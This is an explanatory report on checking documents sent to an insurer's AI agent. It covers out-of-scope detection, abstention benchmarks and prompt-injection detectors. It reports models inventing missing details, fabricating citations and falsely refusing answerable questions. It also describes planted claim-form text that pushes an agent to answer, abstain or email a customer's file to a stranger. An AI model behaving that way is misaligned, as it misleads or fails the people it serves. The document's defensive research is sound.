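A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and its training doesn't push it to learn any others. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has a feature separating the two animals. Similarly, if the insurer's sorter recognises invoices by their columns of figures, it might mislabel the tax form, which has them too.

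Measuring distance doesn't help if the network never learned features that distinguish out-of-scope inputs from in-scope ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured detection by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a random in-scope input is scored as more in-scope than a random out-of-scope one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, because the network represented dogs much as it represented cats.

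Even when useful features exist, the detector has to use the right ones. With larger image classifiers, keeping only the feature combinations that best identified one set of unfamiliar pictures raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average, but those combinations worked less well on other sets. Confidence scores also wrongly flag in-scope inputs that are merely ambiguous.

Li and colleagues conclude that the approach has no simple fix, even if developers train the model on examples of unfamiliar inputs. An insurer that keeps receiving the same few wrong forms could still benefit from such training, because recognising those forms matters more to it than recognising every possible new one.

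### Tests on document images

The standard test of document classifiers is RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters and invoices. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) added two sets of documents from web searches and a public archive. The first has 1,002 mostly newer documents that belong to the 16 categories, and the second has 3,415 that belong to none of them, such as court filings and sheet music.

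The classifiers separated the old tobacco scans from the out-of-scope documents fairly well, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92. When newer in-scope documents replaced the old scans, the AUCs fell to between 0.55 and 0.75. The second comparison is more realistic, since an insurer's incoming documents will rarely look like its training set in every respect.

Larson and Leach repeated the test with more models and 2,915 out-of-scope documents. The table shows the share of these that a gate would catch if its threshold wrongly refused 5% of in-scope documents. (Papers in this field usually print the share that slips through, and confusingly call it the false-positive rate.)

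| Model | What it reads | Highest probability: old scans | Highest probability: newer documents | Energy: old scans | Energy: newer documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image | 32.9% | 7.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% |
| Donut | Image | 58.8% | 16.6% | 80.2% | 25.2% |
| RoBERTa | Text | 18.2% | 30.7% | 12.8% | 39.9% |
| LayoutLM | Text and its position | 41.9% | 32.4% | 16.6% | 40.5% |
| SigLIP 2, not trained on RVL-CDIP | Image | 7.1% | 63.0% | 36.5% | 19.8% |

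A gate that refused 5% of documents at random would catch 5% of the out-of-scope ones, so ResNet-50 was almost useless on newer documents. Larson and Leach suggest that the image models had learned what old scans look like and had been detecting the clean, modern appearance of the out-of-scope documents. Some models had also learned to recognise the identification codes lawyers stamped on the tobacco papers. Erasing the codes from the old scans reduced the AUC of image models trained with them by 2.3 to 8.1 points.

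SigLIP 2, a vision-language model, compares each page with captions such as "This is a photo of a letter document". It did well on newer documents because it recognised most of the in-scope ones. It did badly on old scans because it classified only 54% of them correctly and had low confidence on many. Even at its best result in the table, a 63% detection rate, a gate would block many acceptable documents. If 200 of an insurer's 10,000 documents were out of scope, it would stop 126 of them along with 490 acceptable ones.

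Correcting training labels improved the detection of out-of-scope documents. Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of RVL-CDIP's labels were wrong. After they retrained LayoutLMv3, a model that reads text, position and image, on corrected labels, the share of out-of-scope documents it caught among newer documents rose from 25.9% to 52.1% with the energy score. RoBERTa's detection improved because it became more confident about in-scope documents, even though its average highest probability on out-of-scope documents also rose, from 0.927 to 0.952.

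### Asking a model directly

Instead of using scores, developers can let a language model answer "none of the above". Larson and Leach gave four models the recognised text of 2,909 out-of-scope documents, along with a list of the 16 categories and that extra option. They wrote three prompts: one with only the category names, one with definitions based on the collection, and one with general definitions.

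Depending on the prompt, Llama 4 Maverick rejected 3.1% to 8.0% of the documents, Mistral 7B rejected 8.3% to 20.1%, gpt-oss-20b rejected 37.2% to 59.0%, and Qwen 3 32B rejected 50.7% to 64.2%. More than half of Mistral's rejections came from labels it invented, such as "legal_document", so a gate should treat any unlisted answer as a rejection. These models date from 2023 to 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

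All four models rejected the most documents when given general definitions. This doesn't show that those definitions make the best prompt, because a model that always answered "none of the above" would have scored 100%, and Larson and Leach did not measure how often the models rejected in-scope documents when that option was available.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in a related task. The researchers took 1,000 questions about images, including documents and medical scans, and showed each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Another AI model judged the responses, and the researchers checked its judgements against 420 human labels. The ten vision-language models tested, before any training to decline, answered as if they had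 the right image in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases where the image was blank or wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained the models in two stages. The first taught them to match each question with its correct image rather than with others. The second taught them to decline to answer when the same questions came with blank or wrong images. This reduced the error rate to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The models stopped answering questions about blank images, though counting dark pixels could also have caught those. Most remaining mistakes involved wrong images of the right kind, comparable to accepting another customer's invoice.

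The training also made models sometimes decline when the image was right. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different random seeds, the false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. A good result from one run doesn't guarantee the same from the next, so an insurer would have to test the particular model it deployed.

### What no detector can guarantee

Better scores can't remove the problem entirely. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) analyzes when a detector trained only on in-scope examples can succeed against unknown kinds of input, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as its training set grows, for every combination of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs under consideration.

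Detection isn't learnable if those combinations are unrestricted. When some inputs could belong to either group, the best decision depends on how common they are in each, but the training data contain no information about the out-of-scope group.

A detector can still fail when in-scope and out-of-scope documents don't overlap. Suppose the insurer trains a detector on 10,000 invoices, all in pounds. Euro invoices might be in scope but missing from the sample by chance, or they might be out of scope. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector will treat a euro invoice the same way in both and be wrong in one. A larger sample could settle the euro question, but without further assumptions other gaps will remain. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee success for every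 non-overlapping pair of groups, even if it can keep collecting examples indefinitely.

Detection becomes learnable if every out-of-scope input is more than some known distance τ from every in-scope one. The detector can then accept inputs that lie within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule accepts no out-of-scope inputs, and it wrongly rejects fewer in-scope ones as the examples cover more of the in-scope region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the same number of examples is enough in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for non-overlapping groups if the probability density of either group changes smoothly.

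Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on popular benchmarks because those benchmarks happen to have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between in-scope and out-of-scope inputs. An insurer can't confirm that its own documents are separated this clearly, because it doesn't know what will arrive. Sheet music probably differs greatly from any invoice, but a quotation for repairs that never took place may differ by one word.

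### Novelty that does no harm

A document can be unfamiliar without causing any mistakes. Researchers distinguish *covariate shift*, in which inputs look different but still have one of the known labels (an invoice from a new repair firm), from *semantic shift*, in which they belong to a new class (the tax form).

Whether covariate shift reduces accuracy depends on the model. After training on corrected labels, LayoutLM correctly classified 96.7% of both the old test scans and the 1,002 newer documents. A gate that rejected everything unlike a tobacco-company scan would have discarded about 969 documents that LayoutLM classified correctly. The accuracy of AlexNet, an older model that uses only the image, fell from 92.8% to 73.1%. The same gate would have prevented about 270 of AlexNet's errors, but it would also have rejected 732 documents that AlexNet got right.

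The harm can also come mostly from one type of document. LayoutLMv3, trained on the original labels, correctly classified 83.7% of the newer documents but only 16% to 31% of the handwritten ones. The 176 handwritten pages accounted for most of its errors, so refusing only handwriting would have been much better than refusing all the newer documents.

Some failures on unfamiliar documents can be fixed. *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models often omit text, produce broken tables or repeat themselves endlessly when a page has an unfamiliar layout. Adding a short description of the layout to the prompt raised an extraction accuracy score from 0.37 to 0.92 (maximum 1) on 10,000 such pages. This made processing 15% slower, but an insurer might well prefer that to refusing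 the pages.

The insurer can find out whether the tax form's novelty matters by having staff check the agent's work on a sample. If the agent handles 100 randomly chosen tax forms of this type without a mistake, its error rate on such forms is probably below 3%. The insurer can then decide whether that is low enough to add the form to the types its gate accepts.

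## Can a language model decline when a document does not support an answer?

A document can be legible, honest and of a familiar type but still not answer the question the insurer's agent has to settle. A plumber's letter may describe a burst pipe but omit the date it burst, or give 3 March in one paragraph and 5 March in another. The question may also rest on a false premise, as when the agent is asked why the claimant turned down a repair that nobody offered. A check on the document alone can't catch these problems, because the same letter may fully support an answer to a different question, such as which room flooded.

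*Abstention* means that a model declines to answer because its answer would probably be wrong or unsupported. A little training, or one added sentence in the prompt, can make language models abstain far more often, but it is harder to make them abstain on the right questions.

### Abstention and safety refusal

Models also refuse harmful requests that they could fulfil. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, compared this refusal with abstention on unanswerable questions inside three open models. Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones to get a direction. They did this for missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises, then extracted the component that the three directions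 shared most.

Adding that component while a model was writing made it abstain on 88% to 93% of the trivia questions it would otherwise have answered. A safety direction, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, also made models decline, but in different words. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra did), Llama 3.1 replied under the abstention direction that there was no record of such a person. Under the safety direction, it replied that it couldn't provide the information.

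However, the two behaviours are linked. Subtracting the abstention direction also made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have declined. Removing the overlap between the directions weakened this effect in two of the three models but didn't eliminate it. A developer who adjusts a model to abstain less should therefore retest its safety refusals.

### Measuring a model's doubt

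Developers can use several methods to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. The method that needs the least computation uses the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, and flags answers that contain an improbable token. It can also flag a correct answer that the model could have worded in several ways.

Another method asks the same question repeatedly and compares the answers. *Semantic entropy* groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

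entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If the agent gives 3 March four times and 5 March once, the entropy is 0.50. Five different dates would give 1.61. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores zero, so this method misses consistent errors.

Developers can also ask the model whether its answer is correct. In one version, P(True), software compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token, then adjusts the result using a calibration set.

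Yang and colleagues compared methods for judging whether Qwen3-4B could solve a maths problem. Their score weights solvable and unsolvable problems equally and has a maximum of 1. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, simple agreement among five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy 0.75. The version they trained with rewards scored 0.80. Training models to copy the correct judgements instead did far more damage to their maths performance, with six models keeping an average of only 34% of their original performance.

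A separate component can also learn which answers to release. Terven and colleagues trained one on 8,000 question-answer pairs from Qwen3-14B. On new questions from the same collection, it released 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. Their P(True) confidence filter released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a second collection, the trained component did better than the filter but scored worse than a system that never answered.

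### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others are subjective, unclear, or missing a necessary detail. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without stating its weight. The benchmark also includes maths and science questions made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

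The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer. A language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The researchers also found that most abstentions were appropriate.

Results for the 20 models ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on a medical one. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

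Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, were worse at abstaining than ordinary ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning models' abstention was 24% lower on average. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. An instruction describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model.

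The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025 or before, so it may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Later work on small models also finds a gap between detecting a problem and declining to answer. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, report that when Qwen3-4B's reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise, the model still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures detection and abstention separately because of this gap.

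### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead of declining because of the way developers test them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If two models know the same facts and only one admits uncertainty, the one that guesses will rank higher, and developers who train for high rankings will favour guessing.

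Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their remedy is to state a threshold *t* in the question. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, so by Chow's rule a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*.

Some evidence fits this account. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one model after each stage of its training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But the two earlier stages had improved abstention in most situations, so training after the initial learning from text doesn't always discourage it.

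In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the incentive account with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Later training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply, but only in models that had gone through this training. Naboulsi had predicted that later training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but this pattern didn't appear. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they didn't have. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven".

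*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the account entirely, arguing that a model only computes the next token and never chooses whether to answer. This objection is weak because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable.

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt does little to help small models decide when to abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold. According to Moon, four frontier models tested by Kalai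 and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. When Moon compared the threshold with an adjusted P(True) score this way, the system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% and 4% at 90%. An insurer can therefore control how often the system answers, but not how often it is right. When Moon adjusted the score on one dataset and applied the 75% threshold to another, the system did worse than if it had always abstained.

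### Training to abstain or selecting afterwards

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training questions whose correct response is "I don't know" because the answer depends on an unspecified source or date.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what training a model to abstain adds over withholding the least confident answers of a model without that training. They compared error rates at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). At a given coverage, a method can have fewer errors either because it answers better or because it withholds more of the wrong answers.

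Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. Training fixes 60 of those errors and introduces 20 new ones, a net reduction of 40. The trained model also declines 300 questions, 240 of which the original model would have got wrong. It therefore makes 400 − 40 − 240 = 120 errors in 700 answers, or 17%. If an external selector instead withheld 300 of the original model's answers, including 240 wrong ones, 160 errors would remain in 700 answers, or 23%. The trained model's lower error rate comes entirely from answering a net 40 more questions correctly, not from abstaining better.

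The training method TruthRL rewards correct answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. Of the questions that TruthRL models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. Choosing which questions to decline by token probability gave 59.5%, and choosing by semantic entropy gave 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a small classifier, applied to the model's internal numbers, to select which answers to withhold. This method's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, while TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models. All the models were small and answered from memory, so the result may not hold for questions about documents.

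The external classifier also lets developers change coverage without retraining. Zhang and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining under TruthRL. A model that maximised its reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 25%, 50% or 75% respectively. Yet coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Such a small effect from large changes in the reward is hard to reconcile with the incentive account.

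Very little training of another kind can greatly change whether a model declines. Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on one problem about the price of a payphone call, with the initial rate omitted. The model wrote 32 responses at each of ten training steps. A frozen copy, which was also instructed to abstain if the question was unanswerable, assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens in those responses. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The table gives the results on 744 test questions in mathematics, history and science.

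| Version of Qwen3-4B | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on one problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Restoring the missing rate to the training problem eliminated the improvement, so the improvement depended on the missing information. The model could evidently already recognise such gaps and needed only a little training to act on them. The payphone problem may be a favourable example, though. Training on each of six other unanswerable problems gave lower overall accuracy, and two gave almost no improvement.

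More than half of the test questions were unanswerable, which also makes the method look better than it would with fewer such questions. If an insurer's agent faced 1,000 questions, 50 of them unanswerable, training on the payphone problem would produce about six more correct abstentions than just adding the instruction, but about 30 fewer correct answers. If ten updates can change abstention this much, an insurer should also measure abstention again after every update to its model.

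### Questions about retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the best-matching passages in the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the passages as sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. Incomplete or contradictory passages are insufficient. A separate model can check this without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, classified 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases correctly.

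Supplying documents made models decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when given no documents but only 18.6% when given them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that fall was desirable, because the documents contained many of the answers. But when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

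The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages correctly, by guessing between a few options or using facts from training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against declining every question with insufficient passages. They used a simple statistical model to combine the sufficiency check with the language model's confidence. This raised accuracy among the answered questions by up to 10 percentage points, though in one case it made no difference. An insurer has less reason to keep unsupported answers, because a model can't know from training when a particular customer's pipe burst, and even a correct guess would put a date in the file that no document supports.

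Sufficiency is hard to measure because test collections often mark only some of the passages that contain an answer, so a system that finds an unmarked one may appear to have failed. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) found that, with these incomplete labels, the search engine's matching score predicted insufficiency better than any of the language models that read the passages (0.73 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). Labels based on what the passages said led to different conclusions about when models abstained.

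Whether a model declines also depends on how the system stores the document. *Cartridges++* (2026) paired questions with unrelated documents from the same field. Models that were given the full text, or that used some kinds of compression, abstained on 36% to 98% of the questions. Models using one method that trains a compact memory of the document abstained on at most 10%.

Encouraging abstention also leads models to decline questions they can answer. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models and found that adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt produced 272 new abstentions on answerable ones. In 76% of these cases, the model's earlier answer had matched the correct one reasonably well. The declined questions were not detectably harder for the models than those they still answered. In pilot runs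 for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions on questions that the retrieved text answered. An insurer that counted only wrong answers would miss these false rejections.

### Why abstention is a weak gate

Abstention can't protect an insurer from a document that is clear, consistent and false. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a passage with the wrong date counts as sufficient because it supports an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Small models told to abstain when a passage was misleading did not reliably do so.

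A hostile document may also influence whether the model abstains, because the model has to read it before deciding. Moon trained a model that answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to more than 93%. Moon didn't test text planted in a document, but an attacker could try something similar in a claim form. The text could push the model to answer confidently, or to abstain on honest claims until staff had a backlog. A separate sufficiency check reads the same text, so an attacker may be able to influence it too. Keeping the threshold in ordinary code prevents the document from changing it, but the document could still affect the confidence score.

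Abstention also affects only the answer. An agent that declines to state the claim's total may already have followed a planted instruction to email a customer's file to a stranger.

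## Can a detector recognise a document that carries planted instructions?

Abstention doesn't stop an agent from obeying planted instructions, so developers also build detectors that look for them. In tests with simulated agents, the best detectors catch most injections and almost never flag a harmless output. However, a detector that scores best on one test often fails another, and many flag harmless text that mentions instructions or security.

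### Four kinds of detector

The most common detectors are small classifiers. These are language models with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, trained on labelled examples of harmless and injected text. A classifier usually receives only the text, so it has to assess a sentence such as "forward this to the accounts team" without knowing what the user asked the agent to do.

A *judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives the user's request and the text. Liu asks the model whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for, and scores the text by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". A judge can detect that an instruction to send money doesn't fit a request to summarise a letter, but this requires running a model with billions of parameters on every document.

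In a *known-answer test*, the detector gives a model a simple task with a known answer, such as repeating a code word, and adds the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the code word, something in the text probably diverted it.

The fourth kind reads the numbers inside the agent's own model while it processes the text. The simplest version is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already calculated, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer that rents a model over the internet won't have. Kale and Vishwanath report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

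Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, timed several detectors on the same graphics processor.

| Detector | Kind | What it reads | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, Prompt Guard 2 | Small classifier | The text | 0.05 |
| PVDetector | Internal activity | The model's hidden states | 0.11 |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer test | A second model's response to the text | 1.45 |
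| Attention Tracker | Internal activity | Which parts of the input the model attends to | 1.59 |

The comparison didn't include a language-model judge, but Kale and Vishwanath put the time for such a check at about a second per item. Developers therefore often run a fast filter on everything and a slower check only on what the filter flags. A false alarm from the filter then leads to another check instead of a refused document.

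DataSentinel also made many mistakes, flagging 37% to 40% of harmless queries to a recipe assistant and missing 3% to 39% of attacks, depending on their type. The test was hard for this method because a harmless query is itself an instruction and can divert the second model. A plumber's letter contains fewer instructions, so an insurer might see fewer false alarms.

### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

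To find out how detectors behave inside an agent, Liu needed tool outputs with reliable labels. AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that completes each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran those calls with ordinary code, without a language model, and collected 339 outputs. All were harmless because the simulated mailboxes and bank accounts contained no planted text.

Liu then planted instructions in the simulated data and repeated the same calls. Outputs that differed from the clean run contained planted text, and the rest were harmless. This produced 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones. An earlier attempt had searched the outputs for the planted text, but AgentDojo splits long text across lines, so the search mislabelled every output containing one type of attack as harmless.

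The same method produced 1,533 harmless outputs and 584 injected ones from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

The main measure is the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, because harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones and a much higher false-positive rate would stop too much of an agent's work. Using the same false-positive rate for every detector also makes their results comparable. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless items used in the test. This favours the detectors slightly, because an insurer would have to choose its threshold in advance.

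The table shows some of the results. The two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and a single flag blocks a task.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Caught at 1%: AgentDojo | Caught at 1%: τ-bench | Caught at 1%: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
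| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

An insurer that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every injection in AgentDojo. Kendall's rank correlation between detection on BIPIA and detection on AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was only 0.28, which could be due to chance with fifteen detectors.

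False alarms were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the detectors' false-positive rates on AgentDojo and on τ-bench. But tests on ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the harmless outputs from τ-bench. Before installing a detector, an insurer can cheaply measure its false-positive rate by running it on tool outputs from past claims that staff have checked.

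Liu also tested two judges, built on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the 1% rate, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections in AgentDojo and 54.3% in τ-bench, while the Llama judge caught 55.3% and 78.3%. Knowing the user's request therefore helped them beat most of the small classifiers, but not the best. The Llama model can't have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ended six months before the benchmark came out.

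On BIPIA, the two judges caught only 14.9% and 8.3% of attacks. The Qwen judge caught most attacks hidden in code but only 1% of those meant to change how the assistant answered the user's own question. The question in its prompt was about unrequested actions and tasks, so a broader one might have caught more attacks, though the effect on false alarms is unknown.

Injections with instructions for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to detect. No method except PIGuard caught more than 39% of them. These injections matter less to an insurer than an instruction to make a payment, so the insurer should measure detection separately for the actions it most wants to prevent.

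Detection rates on fixed attacks like these are upper bounds because attackers can adapt. Liu recommends combining a detector with designs that keep an agent safe without one.

### What the training data explains

Liu attributes the reversals to the form of the training data. A detector works on inputs that resemble its training examples, even if the attacks are new. BIPIA's attacks are split into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs but no attacks from the test half. PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections when Liu used both halves and 95.1% with the test half alone, so recognising particular attacks made little difference. The two halves came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of email and table.

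PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of tool outputs with one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. With only nine attacks in the second group, the small difference means little, but training on an attack gave no large advantage in detecting it in a tool output.

Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched five of its training sources and found no text copied from the attacks in the three test sets.

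This account fits PIGuard well, but it fits other detectors less well. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of injections in AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, but it caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough data to audit, and the search could find exact copies but not paraphrases. Horizon-Labs is also newer than PIGuard and has more parameters, and either difference could explain part of its lead.

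A document's layout also affects false alarms. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, so that PIGuard received only the values, reduced its false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold with no loss of detection. However, at a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections.

Even a test on texts left out of training can exaggerate a detector's ability. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) explains that when developers split a dataset randomly, attacks with similar wording end up in both the training and test sets, so a detector can pass by recognising the wording. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, measured this effect using about 460,000 submissions to a public contest to attack an email assistant.

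Their classifier predicted whether a submission would make the assistant call a tool. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of tool-calling submissions found, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.527 when the training and test data were split at random, but only 0.077 when it was trained on the contest's first phase and tested on the second. An insurer should likewise test a detector on documents that arrived after those in its training data.

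### Harmless text about instructions

A cyber-insurance claim may quote the phishing email that caused the loss, and a contractor's invoice may include steps for resetting an alarm. Some detectors flag such text because it contains words common in attacks, a fault called *over-defence*. The NotInject dataset tests for this fault with 339 harmless texts that contain words such as "ignore".

Hashmi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based on the words and phrases in a text, on the contest attacks and BIPIA. It flagged 65.2% of the NotInject texts. After they added other NotInject texts to the training data as harmless examples, it flagged 0.6%, and its F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising the threshold worked much worse. A detector trained on the contest data alone caught only 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA when its threshold was high enough to flag only about 5% of NotInject.

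They also examined a sample of false alarms. Ordinary technical instructions accounted for 30%, discussions of security or computer platforms for 26%, words with more than one meaning for 20%, and creative or role-playing prompts for 16%.

The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.6% on other harmless text, because the training and test examples came from the same small collection. *PIDS-Bench* also tested adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on texts its researchers had written in a similar style, but the rate stayed far above 10% on harmless prompts from public collections of conversations.

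Without the look-alikes, the best classifier trained for *PIDS-Bench* had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test texts but flagged 31.4% of 872 public prompts that mentioned topics such as security or instructions. No threshold brought that figure below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. In one training run, the classifier gave about a third of all the harmless test texts on these topics a high attack score, at least 0.9. A list of suspicious phrases flagged 22.9% of those harmless texts but caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test, so the vocabulary alone causes many false alarms.

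These texts were chosen for their subject, so the rates don't predict how often a detector would flag an insurer's ordinary post. Two of the classifiers also flagged about a quarter of ordinary, harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights, but at most 0.2% of medical ones. One of the two had a rate on the legal texts that varied widely between training runs. An insurer that receives solicitors' letters should include them in its tests.

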